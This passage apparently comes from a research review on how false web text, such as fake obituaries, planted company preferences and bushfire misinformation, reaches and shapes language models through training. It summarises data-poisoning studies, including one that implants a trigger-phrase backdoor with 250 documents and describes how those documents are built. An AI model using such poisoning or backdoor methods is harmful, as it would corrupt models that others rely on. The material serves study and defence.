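To test whether text that gets into a corpus changes the model trained on it, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in passages that favoured one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). These passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The team then gave each model new pairs of statements that differed only in which company they favoured, and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the one that matched the planted preference.

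The table shows how many percentage points higher that score was than the score of a model of the same size trained without the passages. The sample conversations used for tuning contained none of the planted text.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
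| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, base models of every size shifted by about the same amount. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Tuning therefore removed most of the passages' influence on the larger models before users would interact with those models.

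The results in the table come from passages laid out as a conversation. Graf and colleagues also tried passages without speaker labels, which are closer to the prose of an article. These moved the largest base model by 18.2 points but had essentially no effect after tuning (−0.3). On this evidence, a false claim in ordinary prose can change a base model considerably and still have no visible effect on the finished chatbot.

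There are reasons not to rely on that too much. The largest model tested is far smaller than commercial models. The planted text expressed a preference between famous companies, which the corpus already covered extensively, whereas a fabricated story may be the only text on its subject. Tuning may also have hidden the preference without erasing it, because the team questioned the tuned models in a chat format that the unlabelled passages did not use. By contrast, Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals persisted through further training unless that training included the true capitals.

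Even the lowest dose, 0.001 percent of the training tokens, involved a lot of repetition. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest, so its lowest dose was 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens a passage, that is about 10,000 passages. Only 40 were different, so the largest model trained on each about 260 times. The smallest trained on each about 13 times at the same percentage, which may explain why the effect of the lowest dose grew with model size. A fabricated story with a few dozen copies online would be far below the dose that the largest model received.

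### Which sites admit the crawlers

Filters can only keep pages that a crawler has collected, and reputable publishers increasingly ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore these requests, but earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally follow them.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 sites with a record of publishing misinformation. Of the reputable sites, 60.0 percent barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The gap had grown quickly since September 2023, when only 23 percent of the reputable sites had such a rule. By May 2025, 48.3 percent of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's own crawler, compared with 3.1 percent of the misinformation sites.

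If the crawler obeyed all those rules, the sample would shrink to about 1,640 reputable sites and 480 unreliable ones, and the unreliable share would rise from about 13 percent to 22.5 percent. This calculation counts sites, which differ enormously in size, and ignores articles that earlier crawls had already stored. But such rules are more likely to block a news report that corrects an invented story than the story itself, so blocking could turn some well-covered subjects into data voids for a model.

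Some sites refuse to serve a page when a crawler identifies itself, whatever their robots.txt files contain. Reputable and misinformation sites differed less in this than in their robots.txt files. About a quarter of each group blocked ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, while 18.0 percent of reputable sites and 10.2 percent of misinformation sites blocked a second Anthropic crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that publishers' resources or business models may explain part of the difference in robots.txt files. Their list of misinformation sites came from a service that rates news outlets, so it probably contains more political and pseudoscientific sites than short-lived celebrity hoax sites.

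### The share of machine-written text

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written vary widely, partly because they count different things. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives and corrected for errors made by the programs that detect machine-written text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

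Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but didn't correct for text it missed. The gap probably comes from differences in the correction, the weighting and the choice of pages. Language doesn't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

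Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center put the share at over a third among pages published since the release of ChatGPT. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up about 10 to 15 percent of a crawl, according to Pew. It may still be the more relevant figure for a developer who wants recent text.

He and Govindan counted whole sites, and included a site only if at least 15 of its pages had passed Dolma's rules and a check for duplicates. Of the sites archived between January and July 2026, 20.9 percent were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022. This is good evidence that the rules do not keep machine-written sites out. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed text from several of the newest models.

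Machine-written text can be true, and many of these sites belong to plumbers, clinics and other ordinary businesses. Some look like content farms. The largest group that He and Govindan traced to one advertising account had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life, with more than 290,000 posts between them. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Machine-written sites also tended to rely on one-off visits, with fewer subscriptions and newsletters than other sites. This fits the way fabricated pages make money, but it doesn't show how many such pages there are.

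Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, compared with 11.6 percent of pages from the most central sites. A developer could use links as a rough guide to reliability, but this would exclude many small, honest sites. It would also work less well against companies like Brown Brothers Media, which buy established publications.

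### Audits and disclosure

The most direct evidence would come from searching a finished corpus for sites known to publish fabrications. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of C4, a filtered corpus that Google built from Common Crawl. It found material tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories, so the filtering had let some unreliable sites through. But C4's contents predate the current wave of machine-written celebrity stories, and a comparable count of advertising-funded hoax sites in a recent corpus is hard to find.

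Anyone can run such a search on Dolma 3, because the text is public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledge that they collect text from the web, but outsiders cannot inspect the full list of sites in their training data. Graf and colleagues caution that these companies' crawlers and filters may differ from the open ones they tested. One of the companies may already use a commercial list such as NewsGuard's to remove known hoax sites, and outsiders could not easily tell from the finished model.

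## Invented obituaries and how models learn rare facts

Beth Mazur, who campaigned for people with chronic illnesses, died in December 2023. Within days, at least six websites had published obituaries saying that Brian Vastag had died too. Vastag, a journalist and Mazur's ex-husband and close friend, was alive and on his way to Santa Fe, where Mazur had died. The two had written articles together, and Vastag believes this is why the sites connected them. At least three or four people believed the obituaries, according to Karimi, in *Scammers posted obituaries declaring them dead. They were very much alive*.

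Even if an article gets through a developer's filters, training on it may not change what the model believes. A false story about a celebrity may exist in dozens of versions, but there were only a handful of pages about Vastag's death. His case therefore raises the question of how many pages it takes for a model to learn something about a person who hardly appears anywhere else.

Deborah Vankin, a staff writer at the Los Angeles Times, had a similar experience in January 2024. Obituaries and YouTube videos announced her death without giving a cause, and featured supposed news anchors, a car wreck and a coffin. She heard about it from her father, because an aunt gets an alert whenever Vankin's name appears online. Vankin suspects that the sites picked her because her article about her fear of driving on freeways had drawn a lot of web traffic.

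Matthew Sachman, a student at Georgetown University, really did die. He fell onto the tracks at a Manhattan subway station on 1 January 2024. Websites falsely reported that someone had stabbed him to death at a station in the Bronx, and his family said the pages also got his age wrong. False details about a real death are harder for a reader to notice than an invented death.

### The business of obituary spam

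Faisal Shah Khan, who runs websites from his living room in New Delhi, explained the method to Andrew Keh and Stuart Thompson of The New York Times for a 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Khan looks up words such as "obituary" and "accident" on Google Trends, a public tool that shows what people are searching for and what else those same people search for. When Sachman's friends began searching for his name, it appeared on Khan's list along with "subway accident". Khan could then guess how Sachman had died, take some biographical facts from a LinkedIn page and have a language model write a short article. His site was the first the reporters found that had published anything about Sachman. Little more than a day later, misleading pages filled the search results for Sachman's name.

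Khan said he earned thousands of dollars a month from Google's ad network across all his websites. Marketing experts told the reporters that less than $100 a month was more likely, and that an article like the one about Sachman would bring in a penny or two a month. At two cents each, he would need 5,000 articles to earn $100 a month. An operator who earns pennies per article has little reason to check any one of them or to care whether its subject is famous.

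Mia Sato, who investigated these sites for The Verge, also said in Marketplace's *Why are fake obituaries cluttering Google — and upsetting loved ones?* (2024) that they write about children, teenagers and students with no public profile, because the sites need only a rise in searches for a name. One site seemed to have used ChatGPT to summarize an opinion piece by Mazur and Vastag. Sato later reported that Check My Ads, a watchdog group, had traced some of the ad exchanges that profit from such pages.

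Several sites often publish the same claim in different words. *Are Scammers Using AI to Enhance Fake Obituary Sites?*, by the security company Secureworks, describes one death from February 2024 for which obituaries appeared on six sites within 48 hours. All six versions contained the details from one short social media post, but their wording differed slightly, so deduplication could keep several of them.

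Google responded with new rules on 5 March 2024, and its *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) named obituary spam as a target. The most relevant rule covers "scaled content abuse", which Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether people or machines wrote the pages. A site that breaks it may rank lower or disappear from the results, though the owner can appeal a penalty that Google's staff impose.

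By late April Google was reporting 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content in its search results. That figure includes changes going back to 2022 and covers every kind of poor page, so it doesn't show how many fake obituaries disappeared. Karimi found that most of the false ones about Vankin and Vastag no longer appeared in searches. But the business continued. CNET's *Digital Grave-Robbing*, from 2025, reports that in some searches for people who had just died, obituary spam took the top places for a day or two before legitimate pages replaced it. The reporter's sister had died of lymphoma at 36, and within hours an obituary gave the cause as autism.

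### What a model might learn

There is no documented case of a model learning from its training data that Vastag or Vankin had died, or that someone had stabbed Sachman, and nobody seems to have published a test of this. Google's AI Overview once reported that the humorist Dave Barry had died when he was alive, but that product searches the web.

Suppose a dozen false pages and one true notice name a private person. A model trained on them could learn the false claim, the true one, both or neither. The likely outcome has to be inferred from research on rare facts, meaning facts that only a few pages of a corpus state. The twelve-to-one ratio matters only if the model learns something from so few pages, so the first question is how much it learns from one page, or from twelve.

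In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took a set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each one. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted documents that named both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000.

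People given the relevant text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions were not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, Google's filtered web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30 percent of the corpus. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It fell very little on those with few, because the first model had mostly failed to learn those answers. Deleting a handful of false obituaries from a corpus might make equally little difference.

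Their counts overstate how often a model saw each fact. When they checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents might include three or four that state the fact. But we can't conclude that three or four obituaries give a model a 25 percent chance of learning about a death, because some trivia answers are easy to guess. The counting software also recognised only people and things with entries in databases such as DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, so someone like Sachman would not have been in the study.

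BLOOM is an old model, and newer ones know far more, but they are still weak on rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, describes persistent failures on infrequent knowledge even though larger models perform better on average.

### Gains and forgetting

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) suggests that learning a fact depends on when the model reads the pages that state it, as well as on how many there are. Each time the model encounters the fact during training, the probability it assigns to that fact rises slightly. Training on other text then lowers that probability. This forgetting follows a power law, so it is fast at first and slows down later. On this account, a fact becomes established when the model encounters it often enough to outpace the forgetting.

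Those gaps can be very long. A developer might train a model on 6 trillion tokens in steps of 4 million, which makes 1.5 million steps. Developers usually shuffle their documents, so the twelve obituaries would be scattered through training even if they all went online in the same week. If they were spread evenly, one would appear every 125,000 steps. The true notice would appear once in the whole run, perhaps near the start.

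The paper also reports that models trained on duplicated text forgot faster, and that training with larger batches (more text in each step) made models more resistant to forgetting. The first finding suggests that a model would retain a claim better from six reworded obituaries than from six identical ones. Operators of obituary sites who use a language model to rewrite each other's pages to rank in search may therefore be unintentionally making the claim easier for other models to learn.

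Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, put a number on each additional mention. They trained eight small models, with between 172 million and 432 million parameters, on Wikipedia and gave them a multiple-choice test of facts. The models got 26 to 33 percent right on facts that occurred fewer than 1,024 times, and 79 to 89 percent on more frequent ones. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after *x* mentions, which comes to

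$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where a higher α means that a model learns more from each mention. The best of the eight had an α of 0.12. The curve gives that model a 12 percent chance with no mentions at all, which reflects guessing and clues from related facts. One mention raises it to 19 percent, twelve to 35 percent and 1,000 to 62 percent. The curve is too low for very common facts, where this model actually scored 85 percent, so the other figures are approximate too.

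Twelve mentions raise accuracy by about 23 percentage points over having none. That gain may overstate how well a chatbot would answer someone who simply asks how Sachman died, because the test listed the possible answers and a slight preference for the right one was enough.

### Facts seen about ten times

A test without answer options gives lower figures. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on a version of Wikipedia. They had marked every mention of a person, place or thing in it, including indirect mentions such as "the team", so they could look up which training steps contained a fact. They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps on questions it had to answer by completing a sentence.

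The model reportedly learned 8 percent of the facts that had come up 1 to 10 times between two tests. It forgot 5.2 percent of even those that had come up more than 1,000 times, while learning others in the same group. LMEnt models answered 7.4 percent of all the questions correctly and 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often appeared together.

Making the models bigger hardly helped with facts found in 1 to 100 passages, though it did help with more common ones. But Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts. The difference in testing may explain the disagreement, since a bigger model could slightly prefer the right answer without being able to produce it unprompted. Both sets of models were much smaller than commercial ones, so it is hard to say which result would hold for commercial models.

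The most useful experiment for the obituary question appears in Lu and Zhang's *What the Loss Curve Misses* (November 2026). They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They inserted biographies of these people into ordinary web text and controlled how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. Every fact had five possible phrasings. The model had about 42 million parameters and trained on a billion tokens. Because the people were invented, it could only have learned the facts from these biographies.

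The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer. The share of facts it could recall rose from 20 to 80 percent as exposures increased from about 10 to 100. Twelve obituaries therefore fall near the bottom of that range, and a single true notice falls well below it.

Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in a cheaper way to train models, which does the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers instead of more precise 16-bit ones. A model trained this way on the same mixture needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Its average error in predicting ordinary web text was only about 2 percent higher, so a developer who checked nothing else could easily miss the change.

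The lost precision acts like noise in the updates to the weights. Training software commonly scales each update down according to how large recent updates have been, and noise makes them look larger. In a simplified case, if the noise has *r* times the variance of the ordinary variation between updates, the model needs

$$\sqrt{1+r}$$

times as many exposures. Noise equal to the ordinary variation would therefore mean about 1.41 times as many. Taking bigger steps did not solve the problem in Lu and Zhang's tests, because the noise also drowns out part of what each exposure teaches. Cheaper training probably makes a model a little less likely to learn a false obituary, and equally less likely to learn a true one.

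### Adding new facts to a finished model

Developers sometimes update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested whether this adds facts about 100 people and places. They took 9,171 Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and replaced each with its latest version. Then they trained OLMo and two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the new versions for ten passes.

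They scored answers by the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. On the less common half of the people and places, extra training raised OLMo's score from 33 percent to 42 percent at best. When they included the right article with the question, OLMo scored 61 percent. The larger Llama model reached 47 percent through training and 70 percent with the article.

Gains often disappeared as training continued. In a longer run, the small Llama model trained for a hundred passes on only the 100 main articles. Its score peaked at 37 to 38 percent after three to five passes, then fell to between 20 and 23 percent. Repeating the same pages can therefore undo some of what a model learned earlier.

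Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the models learned the less common names only weakly and temporarily. But at OLMo's best point, average scores had risen by 7 percentage points for the common names and 9 for the less common ones. The researchers counted a name as learned only when its score reached 60 percent, and the less common names started so far below that threshold that a similar gain left most of them short of it. Their method also adjusted only a small part of each model, which may have limited what the models could learn.

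Even the less common names in this experiment appeared in at least 1,000 documents of the original corpus, so a private person with thirteen pages is much rarer than any of them. Country names show how widely frequency varies. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.8 million mentions of Luxembourg and 441 million of China in the corpus for OLMo 2, a later version of the model.

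### Two hundred and fifty documents

One well-known result seems to contradict all this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) shows that adding 250 documents to the training data changed the behaviour of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, though the attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the added documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

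Training on the documents gave the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The models then wrote normally until the trigger appeared in their input, when they produced gibberish.

If facts worked in the same way, 250 pages repeating a false claim could be enough for a model of any size to learn it, and adding more clean text would not help. That would be a serious problem for minor celebrities, since the networks that publish invented stories can produce 250 pages in an afternoon. There are several reasons to think models learn facts about people differently, though they don't all point in the same direction.

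A model has much less to learn from the backdoor documents. It needs only one general rule, that random text follows this phrase, because any gibberish counts as success. To repeat the false story about Sachman, it has to connect one name with a particular cause of death and keep that separate from what it has learned about thousands of other deaths.

The 250 documents also provide a far stronger training signal than the obituaries. The model can't predict random tokens, so each one produces a large update. At an average of 650 random tokens each, the 250 documents contain about 162,500. Twelve obituaries with ten tokens each about the stabbing contain 120 tokens about it. The rest of an obituary consists of phrases about kindness and cherished memories, which the model could have predicted without any information about the person.

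A backdoor's trigger only has to work in the exact form used in training, and a precise backdoor should not be set off by similar phrases. Souly and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and checked that similar-looking phrases did not have this effect. But a fact would be almost useless if a model could recall it in response to only one phrasing, because people might ask how Sachman died, whether he was murdered or what happened at the subway station.

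However, a model can learn facts from fewer than the 250 examples the backdoor needed. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, 100 exposures were enough for about 80 percent recall. Their model was tiny and its corpus short, with biographies making up 7.2 percent of the text, so it had a lot of practice in learning facts about people. Each person also appeared far more often per million tokens than someone with the same number of pages would in a commercial model's training data.

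The two lines of research disagree about dilution. If the gain from each exposure fades while the model trains on other text, a bigger corpus should spread twelve pages further apart and make them less effective. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text between the poisoned documents made little difference. They also doubled and halved the amount of training text for the two smaller models and saw similar results. But when they stopped showing poisoned documents, clean training slowly weakened the switch to German. One explanation they consider for the small effect of dilution is that larger models learn more from each document, which makes up for the longer gaps. The same might be true of facts about people, but testing it would mean inserting invented people into corpora of very different sizes and training a model on each.

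### A worked example

Lu and Zhang's results allow a rough estimate for the dozen false pages. Suppose recall rises in a straight line from 20 percent at 10 exposures to 80 percent at 100, when the exposures are plotted on a logarithmic scale. For *n* exposures in that range, recall in percent is then

$$20 + 60\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{n}{10}\right)$$

In a hypothetical case, twelve sites say an intruder stabbed a carpenter, while a notice from the family says the carpenter fell from a ladder. If all twelve false pages have different wording and reach the training data, the model gets twelve exposures to the stabbing and recalls it with a probability of about 25 percent. With 4-bit training, twelve exposures have the effect of only about eight, which puts the claim among those the model rarely learned.

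Filters and copying also change the number of exposures. Suppose six of the pages are reworded and the other six are exact copies of one text. Deduplication leaves seven. By the rough estimate for Dolma 3's filters, about half of those would pass, leaving four. If all four scored well enough for Dolma 3 to include them seven times each, the model would get 28 exposures.

| Pages | Exposures to the claim | Estimated recall |
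|---|---|---|
| One true notice, kept | 1 | Rarely learned |
| Twelve reworded false pages, all kept | 12 | 25% |
| The same twelve, 4-bit training | 12, worth about 8 | Rarely learned |
| Six reworded and six identical, after filtering | About 4 | Rarely learned |
| Those four pages, seven copies each | 28 | Up to 47% |
| 200 reworded false pages, half kept | 100 | 80% |

The 47 percent is an upper limit, because the model would be trained on the same four texts repeatedly, and duplicates are easier to forget. All the estimates assume that a commercial model learns as much from each exposure as one with 42 million parameters. A larger model probably learns more from each page, but it is also trained on much more text between those pages.

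A model is also more likely to learn a false detail if the pages agree on it. If all twelve pages say that the carpenter died but only five mention a stabbing, the model gets twelve exposures to the death and five to the stabbing. Obituary spam often disagrees on details because each operator guesses separately, so a model could learn that a living person has died without learning any of the invented causes. Vastag's obituaries all made the same basic mistake, and the part of a false story that every page repeats is the easiest to learn.

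When a dozen false pages and one true notice describe a private person's death, then, the model will most likely learn neither version. When asked, it may still guess from what is common in its training data. Chan and colleagues found that models comparing two countries went through an early stage of choosing whichever name they had seen more often, and that this bias faded but never quite disappeared. A model might similarly answer that a young man found dead in the subway had been stabbed because its training data included other subway stabbings. A wrong answer about Sachman therefore wouldn't prove that the model had learned it from an obituary site.

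### Who is most at risk

Training is probably the greater danger for people who are somewhat famous. They attract enough interest for operators to publish tens or hundreds of versions of a false story, but few reliable pages address it. Micky Dolenz, the subject of several invented accidents, fits this description better than Vastag does. A very famous person will have even more false pages, but current news, fact-checks and the absence of real obituaries also give a model evidence that the person is alive. How often a false claim can be repeated before a model learns it, when the model has also seen true accounts, is a separate question. Even a claim that the model has learned may not affect its later decisions.

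Vankin is an in-between case. Her name appears on many Los Angeles Times articles, including an essay about reading her own obituary, so a model has other text to learn from. But bylines don't usually show that the writer is alive, so a model would have to infer that from the dates. Vastag also has published work, but probably on far fewer pages.

Retrieval is the greater danger for private people, because a single page can be enough to determine what a model says about them. Mousavi and colleagues found that a model improved when they gave it the right article, which shows how much one page can affect its answers. A model most needs to rely on the page it retrieves when the person doesn't appear in its training data, whether that page is right or wrong.

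Gottesman and colleagues tested this with false statements. They put a sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome" at the start of a prompt and checked whether the model then completed a second sentence with the false answer. It did so most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. For a private person, the model may have learned no true answer that would compete with the false one. Their largest model was small and had no training as a chatbot, so a commercial product may be less likely to repeat false statements from its prompt.

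The danger is greatest in the first few days after a death. Sachman's family published a paid obituary on 5 January, and the first legitimate news story about his death, in Georgetown's student newspaper, came out on 19 January. Until then, someone asking a chatbot about him could have got an answer based almost entirely on obituary spam. Vastag's own obituary for Mazur appeared several weeks after her death and later rose towards the top of the search results, as Sato told Marketplace. A correct page can help later users, but most of the people who wanted to know have already searched by the time it appears.

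Some chatbots have safeguards. Robert Wahl, a computer scientist who follows the obituary business, asked Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to write an obituary of him, and all three refused. Wahl told CNET that they had found no obituaries of him online. Such a check would offer less protection to someone like Vastag, because it would find the six false obituaries. Google's spam rules don't cover every chatbot either, since some use other search engines. The false obituaries of Sachman also appeared in Microsoft's Bing.

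## Models trained on false bushfire posts

A model can learn a false claim and state it when asked, yet make later decisions as if it had never seen it. It can also answer a direct question correctly while the false claim still affects what it does next. Tian and Rizoiu tested for both, partly with real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Most experiments of this kind use falsehoods that the researchers invented, but people wrote these posts for other people to read. The study is therefore unusually close to a test of collateral corruption, although the researchers themselves put the posts into the training text.

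On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people since early November. Some had only received a caution, and 24 faced charges of lighting fires on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183, or "more than 180", arrests for arson. They multiplied the number of alleged arsonists by more than seven and described charges and cautions as arrests.

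### False, corrected and neutral text

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small pretrained model on another 256,000 tokens. The paper's appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but the main text names the newer Qwen3.5. One version of the training text contained 100 passages from the false posts, each about 45 tokens long, which made up 1.76 percent of the total. A second version had corrected posts in the same positions, and a third had neutral background text there.

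The researchers trained three copies of the model on each version, using a different seed (the number that sets the random choices made during training) for each copy. Every version also included true passages about the wider police action that gave the figure of 183, so a model that wrote "183" could have learned it from those passages rather than from the false posts.

Each model then answered 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which text each model had been trained on, and they agreed on every label in this table.

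| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in reply to prompts that didn't mention arson. Requests for a briefing were the most affected. Seven of the nine briefings from the models trained on false posts included the arrests, and none of the briefings from the other models did. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three seeds gave five, two and eight assertions out of 12, but no model in the other two groups gave more than one.

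The corrected posts worked less well than one might expect. Models trained on them usually avoided the claim about arrests, but they often wrote that 14 people had been charged instead of the 24 given in the text. They had learned what kind of legal action the police took but not how many people it involved. The neutral models made few such errors, probably because they rarely mentioned charges.

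The researchers trained one more model with only 25 false passages, which made up 0.44 percent of the tokens. Six of its 12 answers asserted arson arrests, compared with five for its counterpart trained on 100 passages. Cutting the number of passages by three quarters did not weaken the effect here, but a single run can't establish how the effect depends on that number.

### The number and the wording

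Seven of the 15 false answers gave the number of arrests as 183, and the other eight gave it as 13, 18 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore miss eight of the false ones.

Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the count and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts taught the models about arrests. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four new questions, for 12 answers per combination.

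| What the passages said | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models learned the arrest claim only from passages with the false wording, whether or not those passages also inflated the count. Models trained on the false wording with the correct count could state that 24 people had been arrested for arson, which has the right number but makes a false claim. A check that compared only the number with the police report would pass that sentence. The false wording also seems to have displaced the true account. Models trained on passages about charges described the people as charged in at least half of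 their answers, while models trained on passages about arrests never did.

The effect was weaker but still clear on the original 12 prompts. The arrest wording led to arrest claims in 14 of 36 answers with the true count and 16 of 36 with the inflated count. The other combinations produced none. Changing the wording also slightly changed the length of the passages, and so how much background text each model saw, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

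Many invented stories about celebrities describe the same accident but change its location or the name of the hospital from page to page. An audit that tested for exact details would probably underestimate what a model had learned from these stories.

### Decisions based on the count

Even after a model stops repeating the original figure, it can still give a wrong number that leads to a wrong decision. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models 16 questions about how many people were charged over deliberately lit fires and compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100. The true count is 24, so any reply above a threshold would lead to a wrong decision at that threshold.

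About a quarter of the way through training, the models trained on false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end they gave it in only three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Fifteen of the 22 replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is still above both thresholds, so the change did not correct those decisions.

The false posts caused only some of the wrong decisions. Models trained on neutral text never saw the posts, but they also drifted towards answering 133, and their wrong decisions rose from 55 to 68. Models trained on the false posts ended with 86, so the fairest measure of the damage from the posts is the difference of 18. Models trained on corrected posts ended with 48 wrong decisions. No model in any group ended up answering 24.

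Accurate text in the prompt helped the falsely trained models. When Tian and Rizoiu explained the difference between charges and other legal action in the prompt, without giving the numbers, none of 12 answers said there had been arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. A chatbot that retrieves an accurate page might avoid a false claim in the same way, but it could still repeat the claim whenever it answered without searching.

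### A guessing game with capital cities

The bushfire thresholds are a very simple kind of decision, so Tian and Rizoiu designed a stricter test, a game called Guess the Capital.

1. They train a model on short statements that give some countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. A matched model gets true statements in the same positions.
2. They lay out eight cards with the names of cities: the true capital, the false one and six others.
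3. They ask the model seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the country's capital is one of four named cities on the board.
4. A fixed rule picks the card that best fits the seven answers.

The rule never changes, so a model can alter the choice only by answering the questions differently. The true and false capitals are in different groups in four of the seven questions. The rule chooses Berlin over Paris only if the model's answers fit Berlin on at least three of those four, or on two with the tie-break going to Berlin.

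The researchers played the game with eight models that had been trained on 1,000 false statements per country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched models did. The table shows five of the eight.

| Model | False capital when asked directly | False capital in the game, true → false training | Game accuracy, true → false training |
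|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Being bad at the game could partly explain the result for the smallest model, which picked the right card only 56.5 percent of the time even after true training. But Qwen3.5 played almost perfectly after true training and still rarely chose the false capital after false training. It had apparently learned to complete a sentence about the capital with the wrong city without applying that to a question in another form.

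The false statements also led Gemma to wrong answers other than the false capital. Its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match can be a third city. Someone who saw only the final choice would have no reason to connect that mistake with a false claim about Berlin.

### Correct answers and changed decisions

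The models also sometimes favoured the true capital when asked directly but chose the false one in a game. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still favoured the true capital on direct questions in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed the smallest model's choice from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games with the next larger model.

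The scores behind the direct answers show how this can happen. For the smallest model, in the cases that still passed, the average log probability of the false capital was 18.4 below that of the true one before false training and only 0.15 below it afterwards. On the preference formula, where a value above 0.5 favours the false answer, that is a rise from about one in a hundred million to 0.46. The cases that failed ended at about 0.57. A test that records only which answer scores higher passes the first group and fails the second, although both moved almost equally far.

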